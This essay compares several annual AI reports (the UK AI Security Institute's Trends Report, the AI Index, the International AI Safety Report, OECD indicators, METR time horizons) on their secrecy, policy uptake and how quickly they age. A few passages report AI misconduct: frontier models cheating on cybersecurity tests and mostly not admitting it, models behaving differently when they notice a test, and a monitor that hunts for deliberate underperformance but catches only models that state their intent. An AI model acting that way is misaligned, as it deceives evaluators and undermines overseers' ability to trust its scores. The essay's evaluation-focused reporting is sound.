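Developers sometimes give the institute a model before its public release, or a version with different safeguards. If those safeguards are weaker, the institute can measure abilities that are blocked in the public version. A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer, so refusals can make a model appear to know less biology than it does.

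Ordinary readers have gained less from the early access than officials have, because two years of results reached the public in one batch. Readers benefit mainly from having scores that the developers didn't produce themselves. Keeping the test questions private also reduces the risk that models have memorised the answers.

However, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the institute's biology and chemistry sets, each of which has more than 280 questions. Outsiders found the faulty questions in GSM8K because they could read them. Expert scores of 38% and 48% may mean that the institute's questions are very hard, or that some answers in the key are wrong. The institute has good reason to withhold the most dangerous material, such as detailed laboratory tasks, but it could let a few independent reviewers inspect the questions and publish their findings.

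The report doesn't name the models either. The institute says it wants to illustrate trends, not compare companies. That is a reasonable aim for a chart of the best result at each date, but without names, readers can't compare a score with the same model's results elsewhere. In one test of safeguards, experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's protections and over seven hours to get past another's, but a company choosing between the two can't tell from the report which is which.

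The UK AI Security Institute does not always keep models anonymous. It names GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in a newer study, published on its website, of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity. The Trends Report had used outside data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. The gap was four months on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines common benchmarks, and eight on METR's longer tasks. The institute suggests that developers behind the frontier may tune their models more heavily for the common benchmarks, or that open models struggle more with long tasks.

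### A review of evidence or a direct test

Readers can check a figure in the International AI Safety Report by following the citation to the original study, but they have to trust the institute's private scores. The institute publishes some of its methods, including a paper on its self-replication tests and the software it uses to run cybersecurity tasks, though not enough for an outsider to repeat the main results.

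The review's broad authorship can also give a false sense of how much evidence there is. Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, yet its main trend for agents, the doubling every seven months, comes from METR's study alone. The reviewers point out that the study's tasks don't involve incomplete instructions, limited resources or work with other agents, but they can't supply the missing measurements.

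The institute applied METR's method to a different set of tasks and found a similar pace. Doubling every seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and doubling every eight months means about 2.8 times. Similar results from two teams using different tasks are better evidence than one team's result cited by a hundred experts, although both results could be wrong in the same way if success on tidy test tasks is a poor predictor of performance in ordinary work. The Trends Report appeared about two and a half weeks after the cut-off for the 2026 review, too late to be used as evidence in it.

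A newer problem with direct testing is that models may behave differently when they notice a test. *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), a Transformer interview published for the launch of the second edition, lists deception, cheating and awareness of being tested among the abilities that had appeared since the first. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models the institute examined had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

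Cheating can raise a model's score without any gain in skill, and a model could also lower its score by doing badly on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of deliberate underperformance. It found none, though in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. The monitor could only catch models that wrote down their intentions. Testers therefore need to check how a model got its answers as well as how many were right, and readers can't do this themselves when the tasks are secret.

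The British government presented the results with more confidence than the institute did. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promises a "clear, authoritative picture" of what advanced AI can and cannot do. In its appendix, the institute warns that the results are a snapshot, may omit very recent models and may not carry over to real use. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), does state that these were controlled tests.

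The institute said it aimed to publish regular editions. In October 2026 its website was still promoting the first one, and no second edition seems to have appeared by December. If the next edition uses some of the same tasks, readers can see whether the eight-month doubling continued, even without the models' names.

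## How officials and legislators use the reports

In January 2026 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers used two annual reports to argue that the United States leads the world in AI. Its paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), cites the 2025 AI Index in at least six footnotes. Two of them support claims about what AI can do, and the others are about investment, business use and country rankings. The paper's data on governments' spending plans come from the State of AI Report.

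| Figure | Taken from | Kind of claim | The Council's point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench scores rose from 4% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 | AI Index | Capability | Models quickly saturate older tests |
| Companies worldwide invested $252 billion in AI in 2024 | AI Index | Investment | Better models need huge sums |
| Private investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the US and $9 billion in China | AI Index | Investment | The US leads |
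| Organisations using AI rose from 55% to 78% in a year | AI Index | Adoption | AI is spreading through the economy |
| Spending announced by states and sovereign wealth funds | State of AI Report | Investment | Other countries are trying to catch up |

Private investment matters most to the argument because the American lead is largest there. The Council notes that private money is only part of the total and gives an estimate of $56 billion for Chinese public spending on AI in 2025. Adding that to the private figure would bring China to about $65 billion, but the two amounts are for different years, and a fair comparison would also need to include American public spending.

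The Council writes that "AI performance" on SWE-bench jumped to 72%, without saying which model scored it or who ran the test. Three months later, in the 2026 Index, Stanford HAI put the best result for 2024 at about 60% of the human baseline. Since no baseline can exceed 100%, the best model solved at most about 60% of the problems by this account. An economist updating the Council's sentence from the new edition would first have to lower the 72% figure. Stanford HAI may have switched to a different source for the 2024 scores.

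The discrepancy barely weakens the Council's argument, which also draws on METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. The Council adds that agents cannot yet replace even a remote executive assistant.

The Council quoted a Microsoft estimate, rather than either annual report, on the gap between countries' models. Microsoft estimated that only seven countries have a model among the world's top 200, and that the last of them, Israel, is 11 months behind the United States. The 2025 AI Index had already found China catching up, and Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025) reported that many leaders in Washington see competition with China in AI as critical to national security.

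### From Arena ratings to an "erased" lead

Stanford HAI's best-known capability claim of 2026 is that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". The claim is based on a 2.7% lead that Stanford HAI calculated from Arena ratings by a disputed method. The takeaway at the front of the report gives the percentage and the month but does not mention Arena.

According to the takeaway, American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. Stanford HAI's web page for the edition has a chart of the same data, with accompanying text that says US models "lead throughout". Both could be true if Chinese models were ahead only between the dates on the chart, but someone looking at the chart would not guess that the lead had ever changed hands.

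The claim spread quickly. SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026) appeared on 13 April, the day of the report's release. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, followed a day later, then Fortune (2026) on 16 April and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) on 19 April. Futurism quoted both the full report and a summary by Stanford HAI. In May, Michael Rosen, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, used the figure in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026).

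| Where | Wording | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Full report, as quoted by Futurism | The gap "fluctuated" while "remaining in the single digits" | Shows that the gap moves |
| Stanford HAI's summary, as quoted by Futurism | China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead" | "Appears" and "nearly" |
| SiliconANGLE, headline | "China has erased the US lead in AI" | None |
| Caixin Global | The gap has "largely closed" | "Largely" |
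| Fortune | China has "nearly closed its gap" in "AI bot performance" | Names Arena and explains its scores |
| The Next Web | 2.7%, down from "17.5-31.6 percentage points" | Gives a starting point, but in another unit |
| Washington Examiner | The best US model leads by "a mere 2.7%" | Leaves out Arena and the month |

The strongest word, "erased", came from Stanford HAI's own summary, and the headline only removed the two words that softened it. Fortune's version shows that a short news story can explain what was measured. The Next Web's comparison is harder to interpret because it gives a range, but two Arena ratings have only one difference between them. The earlier figures probably come from ordinary tests, in which case the article compares two different kinds of measurement.

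Rosen used the number to argue for a "vigilant and forceful response" to China. His article supports strict controls on chip exports and measures against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. He writes that the American model "currently" leads by 2.7%, although the ratings were two months old. He also says DeepSeek-R1 equalled the best American AI in February 2025, whereas Stanford HAI had written "briefly matched".

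Congress heard a different account of the gap between American and Chinese models. On 16 April, three days after the Index came out, a House committee on competition with China held a hearing on the theft of American AI technology. One witness, Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, reprinted a chart from the Index alongside his recommendations. But he used a chart from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to show the state of the competition, and wrote that Chinese models lag "by several months or more".

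A second witness, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, put the lag at about seven months. Mahmood used the present tense, saying China's capabilities "are generally considered" to be seven months behind. But Rosen, who was in the room, introduces the quote in the Washington Examiner with "it used to be the case that", so readers will think Mahmood was describing a lead that had since disappeared.

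An earlier paper, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), also found that the best American models "remain a step ahead", although the gap had narrowed dramatically. Luong wrote it in March for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She used Epoch AI's combined index and scores from Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis gave both Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a score of 47, and Kimi, the Chinese model, cost a quarter as much to use. Luong's main argument, which did not depend on who was ahead, was a warning that export controls restrict the chips used to train models but do little about the industrial data China gains by using AI in its factories.

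The 2.7% figure has therefore not been traced to an official American document. MeriTalk, a trade publication for government technology staff, repeated it, and Rosen used it in a policy argument. The White House economists and Luong wrote before the Index appeared, and Chan had the new edition but chose another measure of the gap. A bill or speech may well contain the figure, but its author most likely saw it as worded in the takeaway, without the word "Arena".

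### How Chinese institutions read the Index

Chinese state media put other findings first. Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), which a Chinese government website reprinted, opens with research papers, citations, patents and factory robots. It mentions the model gap later and describes it as "narrowing". The White House economists had also emphasized a measure on which their own country is far ahead. China Services Info, which carried a China Daily article, went further and called the Index a turning point that marks "the end of a long-assumed US lead in AI".

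China's official AI index gives a more modest picture of the country's standing. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state research body, scores 46 countries on 41 indicators. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reported in July that the United States had 78.44 points and China 60.49. The gap narrowed from 22.02 points for 2023 to 19.96 for 2024 and 17.95 for 2025. At that rate, about two points a year, China would need almost nine more years to draw level. The index covers investment, research and industry as well as models, so it can't be compared directly with an Arena rating. But the institute also compared the models themselves, and said the United States leads in programming, agents and mathematical reasoning while China does well in video generation.

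The most detailed Chinese analysis came from Fudan University's centre for AI governance in Shanghai, which published it on the day of the House hearing. *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) names Arena as the source of the 2.7% and says that the gap has "essentially closed". It concludes that describing one country as leading and the other as catching up no longer explains much, because the United States concentrates private capital in a few laboratories while China spreads AI through manufacturing. The two countries, it argues, will now compete over whose approach others adopt, and open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen matter far more to China as a way into foreign markets than their test rankings suggest.

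US private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, and The Next Web's headline turned this into "spending 23 times less". The Fudan writers also noticed Stanford HAI's caution, which the American press mostly ignored, that Chinese government funds had put an estimated $184 billion into AI between 2000 and 2023.

The analysis also describes a "measurement crisis", citing saturated tests and developers who disclose less about their models each year. It warns that laws such as the EU's AI Act assume regulators can measure what AI does. It presents the testing of advanced models as a practical area where China, the United States and Europe could cooperate, since all three face the same problem.

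The Fudan writers treat a 2.7% difference on one public ranking as proof that the countries are level, but they also say that existing benchmarks "can no longer effectively measure real performance differences" between the best models. If the tests can't separate the leading models, a narrow gap might mean equal ability, or it might only mean that the test can't detect the difference.

Finally, Fudan adopted a framework from the Index's policy chapter. Stanford HAI divides "AI sovereignty", a state's capacity to make its own decisions about AI, into infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. Fudan uses these five headings to present China's data export rules, national computing network and open models as parts of one system that developing countries could learn from. It calls the framework perhaps the edition's most important conceptual contribution. Stanford HAI thus supplied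 categories for a policy argument, and those categories may stay in use longer than any score.

### How the reports reach officials

Stanford HAI teaches many of the people it hopes will read the Index. Its *Policy* page describes a three-day course every August for senior congressional staff from both parties and both chambers. The institute also designed a training series for federal employees with the General Services Administration and the White House budget office, and it offers a free online course to public servants anywhere. Staff who attend the August course may consult the Index first when they need information about AI, even if nobody mentioned it during the course.

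Officials can also read a shorter version, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), which is described in its own text as a "selective summary" for policy audiences. Its first point is that the public sector lags behind industry in developing advanced AI as the need for computing power grows. Stanford HAI has campaigned with other universities and legislators for a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power and government data. The finding may be sound, but the institute opened its summary with a problem it was asking Congress to solve.

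National governments can also use a ranking of countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI Index team compares 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, including research, the economy, education and policy. The performance of a country's models is not one of the groups. Experts set the default weights, which put the United States first for 2023, ahead of China and the United Kingdom. Users can change the weights, so a ministry can find out which priorities would improve its country's position, and can also publicize the most favorable version.

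The OECD reaches officials more directly, since its members are governments and their officials sit on its committees. A labour ministry would find it harder to overlook an OECD scale than a university's chart. So far, though, the clearest use of the capability levels is the OECD's own measure of how exposed occupations are to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government it informs, but citation counts would not show what officials did with its results.

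Some people have both helped produce the reports and worked in policy. Stanford HAI lists Jack Clark, a member of the Index's steering committee, under both Anthropic and the OECD. Ian Hogarth went from co-writing the State of AI Report to leading the British government's AI safety taskforce. They can explain a chart to a minister far better than a press release can, but they also bring their employers' interests. Anthropic's model is the American leader in the claim about China, but it isn't obvious which wording would suit the company, because a closed gap could be a reason to tighten controls on its Chinese rivals or a sign that controls have failed.

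### Being cited and changing a decision

Stanford HAI relies on citations, the easiest way to show influence. On its main page for the Index, it says that high-level policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have referred to past editions. It does not identify the documents in which they did so, so readers cannot tell whether the officials wanted a benchmark score or an investment total.

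A report contributes to an argument only if the argument would be weaker without it. The White House economists could drop the SWE-bench figure with little loss, since they had METR's data for the same point, but without the investment figures they would find it much harder to show the size of the American lead. Rosen relies on the 2.7% figure more than they rely on any single number, because his article opens with the claim that China has nearly caught up.

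Even so, disagreements about policy may not come from different estimates of the gap. Mahmood thought China was seven months behind and Rosen thought it was almost level, yet Rosen endorses Mahmood's proposals, which include a task force against distillation. Like Mahmood, Chan thought China was months behind, but he told the committee that export controls are only a partial solution and that most of the effort should go into energy, open models and computing power for researchers. Correcting the 2.7% figure would probably have changed few minds at that hearing.

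Showing that a report changed a decision would take stronger evidence still, such as an official's own account or a draft that was revised after the Index appeared. The Council of Economic Advisers' report ends with policies the administration was already pursuing, so its citations came after the decisions. The campaign for the research resource is a better example of Stanford HAI influencing policy, but the institute worked through lobbying and alliances, not through a chart. In the best-documented exchange between a government and the Index, South Korea's science ministry influenced the Index by getting the country's count of notable models raised.

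None of these documents records what officials believed about AI before they read an annual report. Stanford HAI could find out from the congressional staff who visit each August. It could ask them how far behind they think China is, then tell half of them the gap is "2.7%" and the other half that it is "about eight months", and ask both groups about export controls. If the answers hardly differed, critics of the 2.7% figure could worry less about it. A large difference would mean that the choice of unit affects what staff think about policy.

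### A common reference or borrowed authority

People who disagree about AI policy still need some of the same facts, and the Index provides them. On the same day in April, a witness in Washington and a research centre in Shanghai both drew on the new edition. The United Nations University recommends it to general readers. An official Chinese edition came out on 3 September, according to *斯坦福《2026人工智能指数报告》* (毛, 2026). Few other publications on AI have readers on both sides of the US-China rivalry, and any of them can check the data behind the charts for free.

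The opposing view is that a famous name makes weak numbers look reliable. Fudan's analysis contains several examples. It says that SWE-bench scores reached nearly 100%, but omits the words "human baseline", which the announcement of the Chinese edition included. It says that robots succeed at 12% of "real-world household chores", although the robots were in a simulation. It also repeats the early counts of American and Chinese notable models, which Stanford HAI later raised. A mistake such as the 42% error rate for a mathematics test could enter an official document just as easily.

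Repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is. In September, the Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) cited Stanford HAI for the view that China appears to be erasing the American lead. Stanford HAI now lists the article on its website as news coverage of the Index. An official who has read the Index, the Associated Press and Fortune might think that three sources agree, but on this point all three rely on Stanford HAI's reading of the Arena ratings.

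When a percentage is quoted without its unit, readers cannot easily tell whether a later one belongs to the same series. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at "around 3 percent, the lowest on record". Stanford HAI's measure was lower in February 2025, at 0.4%. The newspaper may have used different data, or may have compared its figure only with the earlier ones it knew of.

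Each view is right about a different kind of figure. Everyone understands a sum in dollars, and the White House economists could add the missing public spending because they knew what the private total left out. People remember only the percentage from the Arena ratings. "About 56% of votes" would have been nearly as short as "2.7%", and any journalist or speechwriter who repeated it would also have repeated what was measured.

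## How soon each report goes out of date

In early December 2026, the newest evidence in the five reports was between two months and two years old. The table splits that age into the time before publication and the time since.

| Report | Data cut-off | Published | Age of data at publication | Age in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report 2026 | Early October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Days | 2 months |
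| AI Index 2026 | February to March 2026 | 13 April 2026 | 1 to 2 months | About 9 months |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Start of December 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 2 months | 12 months |
| Frontier AI Trends Report | October 2025 | 18 December 2025 | 2 months | 13 to 14 months |
| OECD AI Capability Indicators | November 2024 | June 2025 | 7 months | About 2 years |

The State of AI Report has no formal cut-off date, but Benaich writes that he revised it "right up to the last minute". The OECD ratings were the most out of date when published, and the update planned for early 2026 does not seem to have appeared.

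Some charts are older than the table suggests. In the 2026 AI Index, the curve for GAIA, which tests web browsing and file handling, ends in September 2025. The last result was seven months old at publication and is now about fifteen months old. Stanford HAI warns that later models "may have surpassed" the reported scores, but the warning is in the chapter's overview, not beside the charts.

Research papers add a further delay. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model available at the time of each test. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on that index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals roughly nine months of progress. Most papers don't say when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the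 746 papers that give dates, the gap was only 3.52 points, or three months.

Either figure matters for the International AI Safety Report because it mostly reviews published research. A paper from November 2025 was early enough to be included, but the model it tested may already have been well behind the best models.

### A year's gap at METR's pace

The cost of a delay depends on how fast AI is changing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, put the doubling time of AI task length at about 3.6 months. The measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined as the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. Over m months at the new pace, it grows by:

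growth = 2^(m/3.6)

Over twelve months, the formula gives growth of 2^3.33, or about 10 times. If the best model at a report's cut-off could complete two-hour tasks half the time, the best model a year later could do the same with 20-hour tasks. The formula gives growth of about 1.5 times since the State of AI Report's cut-off, 5.7 times since the AI Index's and 10 times since the International AI Safety Report's. For the OECD ratings, it gives growth of more than 100 times.

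The last figure is probably too high. The longest horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is a doubling every 4.2 months, or a sevenfold increase per year. The two measurements come from different sets of tasks, so this is only a rough check.

The doubling time in a report can also go out of date. The International AI Safety Report used seven months, which means growth of 3.3 times a year. Five days before it came out, METR (2026) published new estimates. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was still almost seven months, but for models since 2023 it was 131 days, or a little over four months. A reader in February who used the long-term figure to project a year ahead would have expected about half the growth that the newer one implied.

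### What the tenfold figure leaves out

A tenfold longer task does not mean that AI is ten times as capable. In the basic version of METR's method, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain it, a model's chance of success depends on the time t that a person needs:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the log-odds are zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). If β is the same for every model, raising α by β always doubles the horizon, whether from three minutes to six or from ten hours to twenty.

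Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needed much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no existing measure of AI has equal steps the way a thermometer does.

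The human times are also uncertain. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that errors as large as the differences between individual people could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the doubling time of 3.6 months is wrong by 10%, horizons grow between 8 and 13 times in a year. The tenfold figure for yearly growth is therefore more reliable than any figure for how many hours a model can work. It could still change if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, because the times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler lacked the data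 to check this.

The biggest limitation is that METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a program can grade, and developers can train models intensively on such problems. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's November update included some of these harder-to-check tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models had nonetheless improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

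AI also seems to perform much worse on ordinary work inside AI companies than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that this gap is widening, which means that horizons on real work are growing more slowly than the benchmarks imply. An official with a year-old report should therefore assume that AI has become much better at well-defined technical tasks, and probably less than ten times better at everything else.

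### Three statements from the 2026 AI Index

The AI Index gives 84.6% as the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, in February 2026, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% by November, and that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, verified the result. The share of puzzles the best model got wrong therefore fell by almost three quarters within nine months, from 15.4% to 4.2%.

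The second statement was doubtful when it was published. Stanford HAI writes in its section on mathematics contests that leading models "still perform well below humans" when asked for rigorous proofs. One page later, it reports that Aletheia scored 91.9% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style proof problems, the highest score of any system. It also reports that Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs. The statement better fits the general-purpose models tested on IMO-ProofBench, where GPT-5.2 scored 35.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 7.1%. Stanford HAI adds that familiarity with past competition problems may have raised some of the scores.

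Events in the autumn removed any remaining support for the statement. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's November post *…and the proof is checked in Lean*. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, followed in November, less than eight months after the Index was published.

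The two statements aged differently because only one includes a date. The best ARC-AGI-2 score in February 2026 is still correctly reported as 84.6%, and the date lets readers guess that the current score is higher. But anyone who quotes "still perform well below humans" in December 2026 is making a false claim about the present.

A third statement has held up. Stanford HAI wrote that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had stopped reporting by then, was one example, and ARC-AGI-2 has become another. François Chollet and colleagues, who made ARC-AGI-2, scored OpenAI's o3 at 3% in May 2025, eighteen months before the 95.8%. Benaich reached the same conclusion in October from a chart of the benchmarks in his previous report. The statement has probably lasted because it describes a pattern that each new record on a test further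 supports.

The claim that robots fail at most household tasks may also still be true, at least in the simulated homes it was based on. In his 2026 launch essay, Benaich reports that the robotics company Skild's S1 system scored 66% on unfamiliar tasks, against 9% for a comparable system that took written instructions. But Skild measured this itself, and its score adds up success on individual steps. The AI Index's 12.4% counts only fully completed chores, so the two scores can't be compared.

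A report can look out of date within two months. Benaich's essay appeared two days after OpenAI's manuscripts, and its evidence on open mathematics problems is the nine solutions in Epoch AI's collection. That count may well have been correct for the collection, but it leaves out the hundreds of results from that week. Benaich also called the effect of opposition to data centres on November's elections "unresolved". On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Those votes don't show whether the issue also changed the results for candidates.

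### Trackers that never stop at an edition

A reader who needs current figures can use the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's time horizons instead. Epoch AI updates its index as new results arrive, combining many benchmarks on one scale with GPT-5 set at 150 points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how the method links benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them.

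This lets the long-term trend continue after individual tests saturate, whereas the AI Index interrupts it each time it drops a benchmark. But, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the resulting points are harder to interpret than METR's minutes and hours. A minister can understand "tasks that take a person a whole day" with hardly any explanation, but not "ten points higher".

Trackers can fall behind too. METR added models to its original chart one by one from March 2025, but according to Nguyen and Fithian the series ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR had run short of tasks that were hard enough, and its next major update came in November. At 3.6 months per doubling, the length of tasks that models can complete would have more than tripled in those six months. Nguyen and Fithian thought extending the measure beyond 30-hour tasks would be difficult. METR added longer tasks in November,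 but the times humans would need for them are estimates.

Past values also change, which is the more serious problem. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228, removed faulty tasks and switched to different testing software. It then recalculated the time horizons for 14 of its 33 models.

| Model | Original horizon (minutes) | Revised horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
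| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | Not revised | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's revision lowered its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and raised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, so the measured improvement between them grew from 34-fold to 89-fold, although the models themselves had not changed. Most of the revised values were within METR's original margins of error, which were very wide. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes part of this change to the new tasks, which probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

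Mixing the two columns can mislead when a model has no revised value. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has only its old value, 173 minutes, while GPT-5 has a revised value of 214, so OpenAI's newer model looks worse than its predecessor. On the old scale, the newer model scored about 25% higher.

METR handled the revision well by giving the two versions different names, explaining what had changed and keeping both sets of data in a public repository. Someone who cited 138 minutes for GPT-5 can still show where the number came from. Stanford HAI gave readers less help when it changed its counts of notable models without publishing a list of corrections, so a dated edition doesn't guarantee a stable record either.

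The Epoch Capabilities Index has no editions. Because Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of models together, new results can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. Gringras and Salahshoor needed fixed values for their study, so they used a frozen copy from April 2026. A journalist or civil servant is unlikely to save a copy, and may find a year later that the number on the website no longer matches the one in a published article. Epoch AI could prevent this by archiving a dated copy every quarter. Officials could then cite a fixed number, as they do with the AI Index, and it would be at most about three months old.
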